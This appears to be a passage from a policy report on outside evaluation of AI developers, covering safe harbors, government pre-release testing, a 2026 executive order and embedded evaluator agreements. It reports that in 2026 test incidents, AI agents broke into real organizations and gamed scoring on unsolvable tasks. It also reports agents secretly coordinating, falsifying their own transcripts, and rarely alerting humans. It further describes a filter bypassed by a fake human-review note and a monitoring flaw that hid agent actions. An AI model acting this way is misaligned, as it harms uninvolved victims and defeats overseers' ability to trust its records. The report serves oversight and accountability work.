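*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. To stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers, the paper suggested letting independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies,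 or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already gave some legal protection to people who tested the security of their computer systems. That protection left out much of the research on how models behave. Anthropic and Meta also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a tester whose findings embarrass either company can't be sure how it will decide. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their bounties but not on legal protection, so a company with full marks may still leave testers without it.

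The paper version of *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, went further with three proposals:

- Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that a company could reproduce a problem quickly and judge how serious it is.
- Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw, with a legal safe harbor for the people who report them.
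- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects. A trick that defeats one company's model may also work on its rivals' models, and under an ordinary bounty only one company hears about it.

Bounties, part of the second proposal, have the clearest record of adoption. Congress has taken some interest in the third. According to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, a House committee voted 35–0 in June 2026 for H.R. 9333, a bill that would have the federal standards agency NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws, with a national database.

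A safe harbor should be among the least burdensome forms of outside review for a developer. Researchers test a product that is already on sale, so they do not delay its release, and they need no confidential documents. The main remaining burden is K, because the company gives up some control over who looks for problems and what they publish. It may also fear that criminals will pose as researchers, although a safe harbor protects only people who follow the rules. But uninvited testers can't replace the other kinds of review. They see a model only after its release, when it may already have done some harm, and they cannot see models that a company uses only internally.

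### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release with the developers' agreement. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that testers from both organizations had attacked early versions of the filters for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models before the models came out. They found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get past the filter completely, and Anthropic then fixed the flaw. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how much harm the flaw would have caused, but it is a specific case in which outsiders found something the developer had missed.

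CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

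The release decision helps explain why companies accept government testers more readily than they accept other outsiders. A public institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, so F is lower, and it can keep its findings confidential, which lowers K. It may also have information about real attackers that no company has. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

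The same confidentiality keeps the public from learning much. American officials did not say which models they had tested or what the companies had renegotiated, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. Knowing that CAISI has done 40 assessments does not help a customer tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the testing does little for B.

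The arrangement also depends on politics. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have granted it. CAISI lost a director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the job.

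### Executive Order 14409

President Trump put a second voluntary scheme on top of these agreements in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to set up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
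2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which are organizations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

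The order also states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. One earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order doesn't stop rivals from releasing first, because a company that takes part may hold its model back for up to 30 days while a competitor that stays out can release at once. Participants may get useful test results and some goodwill in Washington in return. The scheme is also narrow, because the test covers cyberattacks but not, for example, help with biological weapons.

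Giving the government early access carries its own risk. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had reason to take the warning seriously because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. A developer in a dispute with the government may expect a higher K from a government review than from a private one.

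The agencies finished the framework by its August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, which is a good reason to keep the test secret. That reason does not apply to the framework's general terms, such as what the government may do with a model and what it will tell the public.

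The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessments, while the government still makes the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would make the assessments more independent, but developers could still decline to take part.

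### Promises that a company can take back

A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. Anthropic's safety framework included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the framework in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

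The pledge was about pausing rather than outside review, but both put a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals do not wait. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and could change it without anyone's permission. It did at least announce the change, so critics could respond.

Other promises lapse without an announcement. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would say more later that year. As of May 2024, AI Lab Watch believed that OpenAI had said nothing more, except that it had shared GPT-4 with METR. A statement like this sets no date or standard for the audits, so no one can point to a day when the company broke it.

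Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them and require each company to report on its progress, for example after six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it. Such reports make broken promises easier to see, so a company loses more trust by breaking one. Reporting wouldn't stop a company from openly changing its policy, as Anthropic did.

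### Did voluntary practice prepare the way for law?

Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that it was meant to be temporary. The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. A law requiring expert testing in 2023 would have needed experts who mostly did not exist. Voluntary work gave evaluators time to develop tests and companies practice in giving outsiders access. It also let both sides find out what went wrong before any court had to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation.

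Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish them, and Illinois, whose law follows earlier ones in California and New York, has since made them a legal duty for the largest developers. Lawmakers could describe a framework easily because they already had examples. The government institutes also learned how to do their work through voluntary agreements. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, likewise says the latest scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The note already advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

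The argument that voluntary commitments gave lawmakers something to copy is weaker for outside review than for safety frameworks. Writing a framework takes little effort and leaves the company in control, so many companies did it and lawmakers could copy it. Far fewer companies gave outsiders deep access, so lawmakers had less to copy. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Some evaluators were trained during the voluntary years, but the workforce is still small.

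Voluntary promises can also replace a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, says those who drafted it knew it would not be enough, which is why Biden followed it with an executive order. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes him as saying that the need for federal action is even clearer now. Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office, and the voluntary commitments outlasted it. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, the federal government again chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord.

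## Outside investigation after the testing incidents of 2026

The best-known incident of that summer began in early July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the break-in, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in of an uninvolved organization's systems on their own.

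OpenAI then chose to ask outsiders to investigate. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood review

METR and Redwood carried out one joint review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost.

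OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The reviewers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

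Those limits excluded some of the most important questions about OpenAI's conduct. On July 4, agents had overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on July 7, four days before the main attack. None of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI should have restarted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the earlier warning signs.

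There is a case for starting with a narrow review, which could establish basic facts sooner than a full investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had said that a full investigation, including how training produced the behavior and whether the planned repairs would work, could take weeks or months. A full investigation would still need to follow the narrow review.

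OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers' main protection was a statement at the top of the report on whether the redactions had removed anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others.

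OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The pressure that Brundage and colleagues described therefore had some effect even on reviewers who took no fee.

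### What the reviewers could see

The evidence improved greatly between the first visit and the last:

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), rising to about 285; the full message data arrived late on the last day | Too much uncertainty for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to study them | The transcripts turned out to cover a minority of the activity related to the attack, about 30% by OpenAI's count |
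| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Coverage of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether they were complete, the reviewers took 100 random messages and looked there for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI had at first preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take substantial time. It then repeated the check on a larger sample, got a similar result and assembled the fuller set.

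The reviewers learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, for example by making the record show one command while a different one ran. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the cases they saw were small trials. If the review had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have lacked this finding.

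The reviewers could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, do most of the analysis. They found that it made errors and described the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

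### What the review added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI and the reviewers both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the reviewers' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report does not verify it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

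The reviewers contributed most by explaining why the agents behaved as they did. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. In their written reasoning, they often recognized that the attack was outside their task. The reviewers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

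These findings help other developers avoid the same accident. They are less useful for deciding whether OpenAI had been careful, because the reviewers had no authority to judge that. OpenAI also reported that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The reviewers could not investigate whether the agents had used their message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

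### Anthropic's tests and the role of Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models broke into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model got into a company's database, another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

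All three incidents happened in test environments that belonged to Irregular, the commercial evaluation company. The environments should have had no connection to the internet. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did have one, while Anthropic's instructions told the models that they did not. By Anthropic's account, both companies contributed to the failure:

- Irregular chose a fictional target company whose name matched a real website, and four runs attacked the real company.
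- Anthropic wrote instructions that set no limits on where a model could look for its target.
- Neither company checked the connections properly beforehand or reviewed the records closely enough afterwards.

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular started a separate investigation and called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" in a statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Neither response establishes which company would have to compensate a victim.

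Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR. Before the review began, while collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment built by the same contractor. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic reached this conclusion itself, so a developer can correct its own account without outsiders. But it had published the first version, which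 put less blame on its models, when public attention was high.

METR got much broader terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators.

### Why Anthropic paused outside cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed internal tests fairly soon. External tests had resumed by August 31, after a pause of "several weeks", according to Reuters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of protection, correct setup of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security, but that work had missed evaluations, and "third-party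 evaluations above all".

Cyber tests are unusually risky because they run a model without its usual safeguards and reward it for persistence in breaking into systems. Better contractors would not eliminate this danger. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

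Suppose a cyber test has a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $500,000, which is small compared with the $30 million that the review in the earlier example was worth to the public, so the test would still be worth running. But the developer and the evaluator would bear little of that $500,000, so they might spend too little on preventing the damage. Shavell's argument about limited assets applies especially to evaluators, most of which could not pay for a large accident.

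Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

1. Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that each task can be solved.
4. Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions rather than as claims about its surroundings.
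5. Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

The third rule also addresses a cause of the OpenAI incident, and the fourth corrects Anthropic's own mistake. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. The rules are sensible, but they give a developer more control over the people who examine its products. A developer could cite containment to delay an unwelcome test, and small evaluators may struggle to afford continuous monitoring. Having an independent body write the rules would reduce the risk of such delays but would not make monitoring more affordable.

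### What the incidents changed for developers

Some of the companies' later actions were documented responses to the incidents. Anthropic says it searched its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and that it paused tests and wrote the new rules because of what it found. OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

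Because of these interruptions, an accident can delay a developer's next model even if no victim sues, so s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, is higher than legal damages alone would suggest. A review that prevented a two-week stoppage might save as much time as it took. But the companies chose to stop, and a less cautious developer could have kept training.

The effect on reputation depends partly on who finds the problem. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could not have kept it private for long. The victims of Anthropic's incidents had not noticed anything, so the company exposed itself to criticism by looking for such incidents. Anthropic pointed out in its announcement that it had found them through its own search, which suggests that it expected some credit for candor. It is unknown whether either company lost customers. Both could tell buyers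 that the models in the tests had run with fewer safeguards than the products on sale.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. The breach therefore cannot explain why the inquiry opened, though it may have given investigators more to examine. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

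Part of the legal threat to AI developers comes directly from the incidents, because California is suing OpenAI over them. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the U.S. Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face case in September, which shows that lawmakers were paying attention but not that they will pass anything. The FRONTIER Act dates from the same month as the breach, but the timing alone does not show that the breach led to the Act. It is also unclear whether the incidents led Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators standing access that autumn, since both companies were also under pressure from employees and politicians.

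## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI since September 2026

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI and kept to seven agreed questions. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works inside a developer with ongoing access to its staff and systems, and can follow up problems nobody thought to ask about beforehand. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

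### The September promises

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, according to the news agency ANI. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

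That phrase set a high standard, because an employee can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask almost anyone a question, although companies restrict some secrets to a few teams.

The White House Accord followed on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

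OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro. A company could arrange such assessments without giving anyone employee-level access. When OpenAI named its assessors in November, it cited the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that stronger promise, though he hopes the new agreements will be a step towards it.

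At least one other signatory, Meta, had used outside assessors before the accord. Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026 for sabotage, attempts to undermine oversight, and awareness of being tested, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. The assessment covered one model and did not involve standing access to the company.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), according to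 UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can then dispute a removal in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

METR had already criticized Anthropic publicly in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator. One case can't show that evaluators speak freely,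 but this one is evidence against the fear that a critical report will end the relationship.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | Reuters names no one |
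| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. Anthropic's work with Faculty covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Reuters does not assign this work to a tier. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

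Because first-tier reviews need approval to be published, the public can conclude less from a favorable one. Suppose a developer commissioned ten narrow reviews and blocked the three that were unfavorable. The public would see seven favorable reviews and have no way of knowing about the others. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a reader of a first-tier review cannot rule it out.

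### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, and gave each organization a different task.

Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the controls on them.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behavior.
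3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI agreed to give Apollo code and datasets relevant to this work, and records of reinforcement learning that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

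METR has two tasks at OpenAI. The first is to look for dangerous or unexpected behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The second task is to test whether the monitoring can detect bad behavior. The scope of this second task was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

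Transluce is checking how OpenAI tests its trained models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score on a task instead of doing the task). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in more detail than most such announcements. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027. According to Infobae, Transluce then plans to examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

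The fourth organization, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will publish some of what it learns, in addition to its work for OpenAI's researchers.

Three of the agreements, set side by side, show how far the terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
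| Length | Reuters gives no end date | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models and periods, for agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property to share | Anything beyond the agreed list, with OpenAI deciding on each further request |
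| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI can redact the evidence | Transluce's own report; OpenAI can redact, and results on internal-only models stay private |

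METR works at both companies, so its two agreements are the closest comparison. It has roughly the access of an internal risk team at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it starts with one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI. METR might still examine that run very thoroughly, since it can study the model at several stages of training, but it would not learn how OpenAI handles its other models.

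METR published its own proposals for such agreements on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reports that METR asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, for experiments on unreleased models, at a level comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

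Anthropic's agreement comes close to these proposals on access, except that it excludes model architecture. OpenAI's agreements fall further short, especially on access to staff. Both companies let their main evaluators publicly describe the limits they worked under.

### What evaluators may publish

A few days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also worried that an evaluator's staff might take confidential information to a rival, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

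The earlier example of a release decision helps explain why the talks concentrated on secrets and not on fees. The largest cost of a review in that example was a $10 million delay. Evaluators who work alongside a training run need not hold up the release, so the cost of delay, D, could fall to zero. The review would then save the developer $3 million in expected harm and cost it $2 million in fees and staff time, so it would pay for itself if K, the expected cost of leaks and damaging findings, stayed below $1 million. Whether a developer agrees to a review could then depend on the terms on secrecy and publication.

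Redaction lowers K, but it may also remove what a reader needs to judge the risk. Another person told Reuters that this had caused disputes between evaluators and developers before. A new model architecture, for example, could be a valuable secret that also affects safety. If it let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, safeguards that depend on reading that reasoning would become weaker.

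OpenAI's terms have become more open since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it, which METR disclosed at the top. The two testers from METR and Redwood who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system that summer worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. The most serious flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

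Under the November agreements, evaluators can say much more about what OpenAI withholds. Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers will therefore know when OpenAI refused a request, even if the evaluator never learns what it was missing. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

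But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. An unreleased research model ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo's agreement has its own rule for information from OpenAI employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact, but it also makes an employee's information much less useful to the public when OpenAI controls the records that would support it.

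OpenAI agreed not to redact or withhold anything from Apollo simply because it was unfavorable. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI broke this promise, because an unfavorable fact may also count as confidential. Infobae points out that the redactions may prevent other experts from checking how Apollo reached its conclusions, so readers will have to rely largely on Apollo's reputation.

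### Access to employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

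OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Having to go through the company may discourage the employees who most need to speak privately. Someone who believes a manager ignored a safety problem is unlikely to ask the company for permission to tell an outsider. The October dismissals make asking harder, since two of the three employees said they were dismissed because of their contact with evaluators. OpenAI denies that this was the reason.

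The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but clear terms would help either way. If the employees broke a reasonable rule, a written list of what staff may tell evaluators would have made the rule clearer to others. If they were fired for speaking to evaluators, staff need protection from punishment, which a company-controlled approval system does not provide.

Anthropic's encouragement to share information is much more open, but it is still only encouragement from an employer. The METR proposal for private interviews would give staff a firmer basis for sharing information.

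### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men.

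Chen also said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts and monitors, that they had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI also did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered inaccurate.

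The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is still one part of one model's training, and the accounts differ on whether Apollo's access will expand beyond that run.

Nightingale argued in a memo that the access fell below what OpenAI had announced and was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". If Meinke's description is correct, the announcement supports the first criticism, because OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, in the first stage alone.

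The scope also matters because records of one training run would not be enough for Apollo to judge all four claims. They could help it judge whether that run gave the model an incentive to subvert its controls, but would be of little help with the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because Apollo would need records of that use. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

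The public would still learn something from such a report, because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The right to explain its conditions also gives Apollo some bargaining power, because OpenAI gains trust by admitting evaluators and loses some when one complains publicly. But an evaluator that complains may not be invited back, so it can't use this power freely.

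### Bank examiners and the problem of six people

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits the working arrangement well. A resident examiner learns how the institution works, sees its internal material and can notice changes a visitor would miss.

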